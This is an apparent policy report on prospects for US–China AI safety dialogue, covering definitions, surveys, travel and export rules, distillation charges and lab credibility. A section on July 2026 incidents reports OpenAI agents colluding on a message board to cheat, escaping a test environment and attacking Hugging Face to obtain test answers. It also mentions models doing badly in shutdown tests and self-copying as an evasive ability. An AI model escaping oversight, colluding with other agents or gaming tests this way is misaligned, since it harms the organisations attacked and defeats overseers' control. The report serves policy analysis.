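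The objection that the two sides may mean different things by "safety" is strong against a signature on a general pledge but weaker against a passage about a specific danger, because a model that copies itself onto another server is the same problem in either language. Siddiqui and colleagues tagged specific risks instead of just counting uses of the word "safety", and they noticed that Chinese tests concentrated more on politically sensitive content. Their method caught some of the differences in meaning but did not eliminate the problem.

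Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began their glossary because, according to Brookings (2025), the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely the two sides could understand each other. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks at their February 2025 meeting in Munich, and that each side defined nine of them.

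In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American participants define a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or make half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. An AI-designed disease that killed one person in ten would not meet this definition. A Chinese reader who took "catastrophic" to mean a severe cyberattack would badly misjudge what the Americans were worried about. The American glossary also defines loss of control, but not safety or security.

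The confusion can also lead to American help being used for censorship. Guest and Williams note that Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". If an American lab shared a good method for blocking harmful requests, a Chinese company could use it to block questions about Tiananmen Square as easily as questions about nerve gas.

The simplest remedy is to leave the word "safety" out of the invitation. It could instead ask, "How do you test whether a model will disable its own shutdown software?" That question is hard to mistranslate, and a Chinese engineer could show it to a nervous manager without explaining what the Americans meant by safety.

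### What joint papers show

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. This includes work on safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and stayed ahead in every later year they counted. Most American safety papers, though, had no foreign co-author.

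These papers are good evidence that many Chinese researchers can work with Americans and want to. Writing a paper together takes months and puts each author's name next to a foreigner's, so it is a bigger commitment than attending a conference.

Co-authored papers are weak evidence about the labs. Researchers choose what to put in a joint paper, and a professor in Beijing can study how image classifiers fail without knowing anything secret about DeepSeek's next model. China may also have risen to first place partly because its AI research has grown, since a country with more researchers tends to have more co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues excluded incomplete data from 2023 and 2024, so we can't tell from their count how well these partnerships survived the recent worsening of relations.

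Joint research can also have larger effects than its sponsors expect. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which made it possible to train much deeper neural networks. Nearly every frontier model now uses the idea, and it has greatly helped both the United States and China. People who want only one of the two countries to lead in AI would probably see this as a reason to be wary of joint research.

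### Rating the risks of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues examine that worry by asking what could go wrong if rivals worked together on safety. Cooperation might speed up AI development everywhere or help the weaker side catch up. It might expose secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers wanted to protect from AI hackers. It could also let one side do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

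They then judged four areas of research against these dangers:

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
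| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the best topic because writing them mostly means agreeing on what everyone already knows. They include company safety frameworks, so a talk with Zhipu about its unfinished framework would be among the safest options. They also include a common definition of an AI incident, which the new incident channel still lacks.

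An agreement to slow AI development would be worth little without verification. For example, American and Chinese researchers might want to develop a way to confirm how much computing power a lab had used to train a model.

The work would hardly speed up AI, because nobody learns to train a better model by measuring a training run. It would also do little to help a rival if the method confirmed only facts that the lab had already declared. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors whose resolution they had all agreed in advance.

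Secrets are harder to protect. An inspector who came to count chips might also see how the data centre guarded them, and building a measuring device into a chip might require detailed knowledge of the chip's design. Researchers are working on devices that don't depend on that knowledge, but much of this technology is immature.

A dishonest partner could also build in a flaw that let its own lab cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would help, but a state with good hackers might still hide one that nobody finds.

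In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but neither ratified it at the time, partly because they disagreed about how to check compliance. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The scientists could test their instruments without trusting each other's governments. This is an encouraging precedent for Chinese and American researchers, who could likewise study verification long before either government accepted inspectors.

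The ratings are careful opinions, not measurements. No area is rated worse than "moderate", perhaps because Bucknall and colleagues chose areas where people were already cooperating or calling for cooperation. They did not estimate benefits, so a harmless but useless topic could score well. Some of them also have a professional interest in dialogue. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both 2025 papers, works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the scientists' dialogues, so the two papers are not fully independent of each other or of those dialogues.

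### The disagreement over evaluations

The two papers differ on evaluations. One recommends that governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities, while the other rates evaluations as riskier than protocols or verification. Evaluations carry risk because a good tester tries to find out the most a model can do, and the methods for doing so can also make models more capable. For example, researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, which was as valuable to anyone who wanted a more capable model as it was to testers.

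In their brief for organisers of Track 2 talks, Guest and Williams distinguish tests for offensive abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, from tests for evasive ones, such as a model copying itself onto a server its developer doesn't control. They recommend sharing technical details about evasive abilities but not offensive ones, because a method for drawing out the best bioweapon advice is dangerous to hand to a rival. It is hard to see how China could use a model that escapes its own Chinese operators as a weapon against America.

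Outsiders ran shutdown tests, which are close to tests of evasive behavior, on DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models, and both companies' models did badly in some of them. That makes shutdown tests a better subject for a first workshop than hacking or biology.

Discussing model testing carries some risk. Tests of whether a model can act alone for long periods may help developers build better agents. If an engineer mentions that her lab has just started testing for some ability, listeners may guess that its newest model is close to having it. Guest and Williams think participants can avoid most of this risk by sticking to published research, though that would make the conversation less useful.

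Chinese scholars have proposed a similar agenda. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao favour talks on testing and loss of control. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun also suggests discussing the difficulty of interpreting large models, biosecurity and terrorists' use of AI, but would not rush into detailed military talks. Xiao worries that one government might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack, which is a good reason to discuss such incidents before one happens.

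Xiao and Sun may have picked up some of these ideas from Americans through the Brookings dialogue. Still, an American who proposed a workshop on loss of control would be suggesting something Chinese scholars have already asked for in print.

### What students and the public think

Surveys reach people who never attend dialogues. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. They recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid each a few yuan.

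About 61 percent of students disagreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26 percent agreed. The 61 percent figure may overstate support for cooperation, because students who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two countries did should also have disagreed.

Students may also have given the answer they thought safest. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Beijing officially favours cooperation. Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not easily control for this.

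The answers about a pause are harder to explain that way. Among the students, 35 percent favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. In an American poll about a year earlier, roughly 60 percent had supported a pause. The Chinese students were clearly less keen, but with more than a third in favour, "the Chinese won't pause" describes them poorly.

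However, only 17 percent worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and respondents ranked it last among possible causes of extinction. An American who opened a meeting by talking about human extinction would probably fail to interest much of this audience. But 85 percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, so a conversation about testing and rules might go better.

A broader survey found more concern. Tsinghua CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) drew on 2,000 online responses from adults in mainland China, with quotas for age, sex, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated 17 threats to China from 1 to 5. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first at 3.60, and the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields ranked seventh at 3.05. Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI ranked thirteenth at 2.86, above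 nuclear war at 2.66.

About 79 percent of respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China, yet they still thought the two countries could work together, especially on trade. The survey included no questions about cooperation on AI, but it suggests that ordinary Chinese people can distrust the US government and still favour dealing with it.

Neither survey targeted the people who build frontier models. The students come closest, because Chinese labs recruit heavily from both universities, and some of the 2024 respondents probably work at such a lab by now. Their opinions may have changed since then, and so may their freedom to share them with Americans.

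## Restrictions in both countries that can look like refusal

Since early 2026 some leading engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba have needed official permission to leave China. If one of them misses a workshop in Singapore, the organisers cannot tell from the absence alone whether the engineer declined or was denied permission. American rules can have the same effect, because a lawyer at OpenAI may advise against a meeting that the engineers want and the law allows. Most of these restrictions are much better evidence of what a government wants to protect than of whether the people they cover would talk.

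### Chinese limits on travel

China's limits on travel to the United States began as warnings. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away. Officials feared that the travellers would give away confidential information, or that Washington would have them detained as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at American request. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings from local officials, not a formal ban.

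The founder of one major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a planned trip to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, which is evidence that the government was unwilling, not the founder. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek declined an invitation to the Paris summit in February 2025, but his reason is less clear. He may have declined because officials were also discouraging visits to American allies, or because he avoids public events anyway.

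By May 2026 some people in Chinese AI needed approval to travel abroad, when previously they had only had to report their trips. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that officials were choosing which founders, researchers and executives to put on the list of people needing approval by their importance to the country, not just their seniority. Nobody outside government seems to know how far down the list goes. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Some people on the list still travelled.

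Under a regulation that took effect on 15 September, the Chinese authorities can stop a citizen from leaving the country if she has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). Exit bans for other offences in the same article last from six months to three years, but the technology clause sets no time limit. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, unless doing so could affect national security.

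CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, concludes in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) that the regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis. China had reportedly imposed one in March on the head of Manus, an AI company that Meta was buying. How often officials will use the new power is unclear. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

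On the day the regulation took effect, the former ambassador Cui Tiankai told a Beijing conference that the two countries should build up dialogue on AI. The regulation and his remarks are both consistent with a government that wants conversations it can supervise. The travel limits are good evidence that Beijing fears losing people and secrets, but they are almost no evidence of whether the engineers would talk with Americans.

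An organiser can accommodate these restrictions by offering video, meeting in China, or allowing several months for approval. The regulation makes anyone who writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, so the letter should describe the agenda plainly. Some Americans will hesitate to attend a meeting in China. Chinese authorities took Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen, into custody in June 2026. The US government says they are holding him improperly, and the Chinese government says it suspects him of breaking Chinese law.

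If the Chinese government refused to let an engineer join a video call about a published paper, that would be much stronger evidence that it opposed the dialogue itself, but no such case seems to be public.

### What a Chinese engineer can disclose

Chinese engineers who attend a meeting may still be unsure what they can legally say. Under China's 2021 Data Security Law and the rules that followed it, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. The counter-espionage law, which China widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" but does not define the limits of those interests. Since May 2024, the state secrets law has also required official bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. This requirement probably matters more at the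 state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory than at DeepSeek, a private company.

These laws still allow a lot of discussion. DeepSeek's staff could presumably talk about the safety tests they published in Nature, though handing over the raw records of a failed test, with users' conversations in them, would be much riskier. But when a law is vague and the penalties are severe, sensible people say less than it allows. A Chinese counterpart who seems evasive to an American may be following legal advice.

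### What American law allows

Three American measures against Chinese AI organisations are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Some of those it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Zhipu; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Supplying them with American goods, software or technology without a licence |
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Alibaba, Baidu | Mainly what the Pentagon can buy |
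| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek | Buying or using its products in federal civilian agencies |

None of these restrictions prohibits a meeting. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its blacklist in June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Alibaba and Baidu rejected the label. Chinese companies feared for their reputations and expected tougher sanctions to follow, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). An American lab that sells to the Pentagon might well fear for its reputation too if it met with a listed company.

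The DeepSeek order applies only to federal civilian agencies, so private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also covers products that other companies build on DeepSeek's models, but agencies can ask for exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). CAISI, the government's model tester, might need one to run DeepSeek's models on its own computers. The order is dated 24 July, although the government published it only in October, so Washington was removing DeepSeek from its agencies while it prepared for AI talks with Beijing.

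The Entity List matters most for a conversation, because American export rules treat know-how as technology. Telling a listed company something in a meeting can count as exporting it. But the rules do not cover information that is already public, or most fundamental research that scientists intend to publish freely. An Anthropic engineer who met Zhipu's staff could therefore:

- discuss published papers, safety frameworks and open-source testing code;
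- say which risks worry her and why;
- listen to anything Zhipu wanted to tell her.

A researcher would probably need a licence to explain an unpublished method of training or testing models, or to hand over private testing software. It is less clear whether she would need one to answer a question about a published paper if an honest answer would include a detail the paper left out. The simplest precaution is to publish the slides before the meeting.

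The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025. This is unfortunate because Zhipu has shown more interest in safety dialogue than most Chinese labs, but its unfinished safety framework would still be open for discussion. The listing has not stopped business with Zhipu either. Tao reports that Amazon's cloud service began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model in October 2026.

OpenAI could probably say more to DeepSeek than to Zhipu, although some export rules apply to every Chinese company. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025. As of June 2026, the administration was delaying the listing to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). The listing announced on 24 November covers one Alibaba subsidiary, but not Alibaba itself, and six companies linked to Megaspeed, which officials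 suspect of diverting chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

Lawyers often advise more caution than the law requires. After the Commerce Department listed Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from meetings on technical standards where Huawei was present because they weren't sure what they could say, not because they were unwilling to talk. The department changed its rules in 2020 so that they could take part, and in 2022 it extended a similar exemption to other listed organisations. The department could write an exemption for safety testing too, and a request for one would be a good sign that an American lab was serious.

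### Visas and the labs' own bans

Chinese researchers in sensitive fields can wait weeks or months for American security checks on their visa applications. A 2020 proclamation also keeps out many graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that the American government believes help China's military acquire civilian technology. If a researcher misses a meeting because her visa came too late, neither she nor the lab that invited her has refused to talk. The delay results from how the American government weighs the risk of spying, and meeting in Singapore avoids it.

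The American labs themselves chose to ban service in China. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. The bans show that the labs distrust Chinese users, but they are decisions about customers, and a company can refuse to sell to people it would gladly meet.

The bans also make access to models more uneven. A Chinese engineer who ran a shutdown test on Claude would probably be breaking Anthropic's terms, while an American can run one on Moonshot's Kimi without asking permission. Government rules can restrict access further. Asia Society reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because adversaries might get around its safeguards. To compare results at a workshop, the American lab would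 have to run the tests itself and share what the law allowed. If it refused to do even that, the refusal would be better evidence of reluctance than any ban on customers.

### The distillation charges

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It says they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used proxy services to hide where their requests came from. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

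The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, so the dispute is mostly about permission. Meta reportedly used Alibaba's Qwen while training its own model, but Alibaba releases Qwen for free.

Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded the next day, and China called the accusation "groundless", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) cites a Gizmodo report of 23 September that China's Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Claude. The inquiry is probably more about Chinese users' data than American property, but it suggests the regulator may be less sure than the ministry that the accusation is groundless.

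These accusations of theft did not prevent official talks. Bessent and He Lifeng held their AI dialogue twelve days later, and China agreed to the incident channel within a week of that meeting. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, who called the meeting a success and thought later ones could take up distillation.

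That test was fairly easy to pass, because the two presidents were about to meet and neither government wanted to spoil the summit. It also involved only governments, and the labs have had no comparable public test. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the arrangement. An engineer at Anthropic may be reluctant to share anything more with Moonshot, and someone at Moonshot may expect the Americans to spend the workshop asking about proxy accounts.

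An organiser could exclude questions about past copying and how the labs detect it. The companies accused of copying include Zhipu and StepFun, whose leaders have signed scientists' statements on AI risk, so the accusation is weak evidence that a company doesn't care about safety.

### Political will without the right institutions

Talks may produce nothing even if both presidents want them and there are no legal objections. One reason is that neither government has a single institution that can test frontier models, decide on national security and negotiate abroad, a problem Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. Asia Society considers mistrust an obstacle too, but says this gap can make talks fail even when the governments have overcome their mistrust.

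Other American agencies besides CAISI also test AI models. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in classified settings since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. The NSA has expertise and influence, but sending a spy agency to talk with China would be awkward. The June 2026 executive order set up a classified test for deciding which models' hacking abilities are dangerous enough to need special attention. An American negotiator may therefore be unable to tell the Chinese what the United States considers dangerous.

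He Lifeng leads the talks for China, but other leaders oversee much of AI policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the internet regulator, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang coordinates science and technology. China's technical institutes have not built close working ties with the security agencies. One of the strongest institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its presence at the talks awkward for American officials.

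Suppose that at the next round both sides agree to compare tests for hacking ability. The Treasury would then have to bring in CAISI and settle with the NSA what CAISI may say. He Lifeng's staff would have to find an institute that can do the work and get the security ministries to accept it. If six months pass without a meeting, people in Washington and Beijing will probably say the other side has lost interest, but both sides could still be interested and held up by these internal steps.

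The argument is persuasive about Geneva, where diplomats and White House staff ran a channel that did not outlast the Biden administration. But it could be used to excuse almost any failure, and governments can move quickly when they care. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August, though a simple teleprinter link was much easier to arrange than joint testing. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

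Asia Society expects an effective arrangement to take at least a year or two, but naming contacts should take much less time. If one government has named its contacts by September 2027 and the other hasn't, bureaucracy will no longer be a good explanation for the delay.

### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks Washington should reject any such deal but still talk with China about the most extreme risks and how to test for them.

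The wider dispute is over whether the controls help or hurt the talks. Domino Theory, a news site, set out the positions in May 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wants targeted dialogue and tighter controls. He expects China to use talks to seek concessions, and thinks a larger American lead would let Washington work out good rules and then push China to adopt them. Anthropic argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would hurry their releases and spend less time on safety. Bessent doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

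Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA Group thinks the controls and the rhetoric around them do real damage. He writes that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". The journalist Sebastian Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression". He would consider trading them for a safety pact, since they have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

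Talks have followed both looser and tighter American chip controls, though this is a rough test of how the controls affect China's willingness to talk. China agreed to the Geneva talks in 2023 while strict chip controls were in force. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and four months later the two presidents agreed to a new dialogue. In November Washington tightened the rules again, and within days Xi called for more coordination on AI safety.

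Beijing does cancel talks over American actions it dislikes, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan, but it has not cancelled AI talks over chip export controls. This is evidence against the claim that the controls damage official talks. They may do slower damage outside those talks, by leading Chinese engineers to conclude that American concern about safety is a cover for holding China back.

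The evidence that chip controls make China more willing to talk is just as weak. Chinese diplomats complained about chips at Geneva, so they may have come partly in the hope of relief. But China accepted the incident channel without any public U.S. concession on chips, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear AI-driven hacking. Bessent may be right that America's lead makes Beijing more attentive, but nobody can observe how Beijing would have acted this year if China had been ahead.

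A direct swap of chips for a promise about training a model would be hard to enforce. China could quietly drop the promise, outsiders might not notice for months, and the United States couldn't take back chips already running in Chinese data centres. Selling the chips in small batches would reduce the risk, but each batch would still depend on checks that don't yet exist.

The Trump administration seems to accept part of Triolo's argument, since it held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid a quarrel. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) cited experts who called this "a positive signal" for relations. The administration gave up little by waiting, and the decision left American labs freer to talk to DeepSeek than to Zhipu.

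## The case for starting while the leading labs have credibility

If Washington leaves OpenAI free to talk to DeepSeek, OpenAI still has to decide when to do it. Some people who favour talks want them to begin soon, because the leading American labs have credibility now that they may lose later. "Credibility" can mean three things here:

- Technical credibility: other developers listen to a lab because it is ahead and knows things they don't.
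- Moral credibility: people believe a lab when it says it is afraid of what it is building.
- Practical credibility: a lab can still change its own plans, so its promises mean something.

A lab can have some of these without the others. A company might lead the world in AI and sincerely fear it, yet owe its investors so much that it couldn't delay a model by a week.

### The American lead

A leading lab loses technical credibility as its rivals catch up. An engineer at Moonshot has good reason to listen to Anthropic if Claude already does things that her own model will do next year, because she will soon have the same problems. Once her model can do everything Claude can, she has no more reason to listen to Anthropic than to any other company.

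Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the gap between Chinese and American models in July 2026, but by late November Chinese models might have been as much as nine months behind. So the American labs probably don't need to hurry this winter for fear of losing their lead, although it could shrink again quickly.

Being ahead is also awkward for a lab that wants everyone to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices "with more force", but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A Chinese engineer could fairly point out that the company asking others to slow down is helping to speed up the field.

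### The July incidents

The leading labs also have some of the worst failures first. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced an unusually automated attack on its systems. The company had already reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of loss of control, though it did limited damage.

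OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research. Around 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work separately, had shared a message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

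Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, describes three cases in which a Claude model got into an outside organisation's real systems. These were less alarming than OpenAI's incident because the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests had left the connection open. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that the company had found a fourth case by September.

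These incidents damaged the labs' reputation for competence. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, and Jackson and Ford date the earliest missed chance to late May. OpenAI is less credible as a teacher of AI safety after overlooking a message board full of its own agents. But it now knows more than almost anyone about how such incidents happen, and Chinese labs have reason to want to hear about them because they also train large numbers of agents.

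The disclosures probably helped the labs' moral credibility, Anthropic's more than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report did not know Claude had been in their systems until Anthropic told them, and a company that only pretended to worry about AI would have been tempted not to look for such incidents.

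### The employees' letter and the labs' replies

About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

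The letter calls for having a way to slow or stop AI development, but not for using it yet. It is addressed to Washington and doesn't name China, so it doesn't count as an offer of dialogue to anyone in Beijing.

By the end of July, 1,171 people had signed, and in September the Center for American Progress put the number above 1,300. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI.

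Both labs welcomed the letter, but Anthropic expressed more urgency. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to "work led by the U.S. government, alongside other labs", as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports. OpenAI also said in a post that the world would need to pace AI at some point in the future, according to a Chinese translation in the news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix)'s *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026). Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to pace AI, "including the ability to slow it". It later said that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to do this "as soon as possible", according to the Center for American Progress.

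More than a thousand signatures would be hard to dismiss as a marketing campaign. Many of the signatories presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money if progress slowed. A cynic could reply that a slowdown for everyone would suit the companies already in front. Altman seems to have anticipated this objection, since he said on a podcast that pacing must not look like companies capturing their regulators or colluding with each other.

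### What wears away trust in the labs' motives

Money is the most obvious threat to moral credibility. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. It was also preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

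Gaps between what the labs say and what they do are worse because they are harder to explain away. In October, a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could be written into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that it was a very bad sign that Anthropic had circulated such weak terms. In November, Amodei repaired some of the damage by proposing legislation that included speed limits on self-improving AI.

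Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them in October. They write that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work closely with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But one of them was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, the kind of person a Chinese lab would want to meet.

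Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that AI executives keep racing while predicting doom, and that they blame China for the race even though their fiercest competition comes from one another. If she is right, a Chinese listener has good reason to ask what OpenAI and Anthropic have done to slow each other down.

### Whether the labs could still change course

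The labs showed some practical credibility in July. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after the incidents and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A company that can stop training for its own reasons could presumably stop under an agreement, though neither lab has adopted a formal pause.

Slowing down may become harder for the leading labs. On the same day in early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down and the company reported that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its human researchers (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, also noted the contrast between the call and the report. As agents take over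 more of the research, a month's delay sets a lab back further and gives a rival that doesn't delay a bigger advantage.

Shareholders will add to the pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh its mission against profit, but they would still find it hard to ignore a collapsing share price. The US government also has more say over the labs than it used to. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. This makes it easier for the government to slow a lab down, but harder for the lab to make commitments on its own.

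Practical credibility will therefore probably fade the fastest of the three, and it is probably the best reason to start early. American labs would have similar doubts about Chinese ones, because companies such as Zhipu also have shareholders to satisfy.

### How the labs sound in Beijing

The July letter and Amodei's September essay asked for roughly the same thing, a way to slow AI down together. But the essay also called for chip controls, which the letter did not mention.

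Phoenix reported the letter without hostility, listing the signatories and explaining their worry about AI that improves itself. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, is just as matter-of-fact. It gives the company's account of what went wrong and does not accuse Americans of recklessness.

The essay, by contrast, drew criticism from the Global Times. Besides its "Cold War playbook" editorial, the newspaper published an article quoting an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". People's Daily reprinted the article as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

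A handful of articles from different outlets can't prove that the chip controls made the difference, and Chinese state media had already attacked Anthropic before the essay appeared. Still, the pattern fits the obvious explanation that people believe a company when it admits something embarrassing and doubt it when it asks for something that would hurt its competitors.

Even the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's proposals biased and contradictory, stressed the need for communication and a consensus on safety among the major AI powers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

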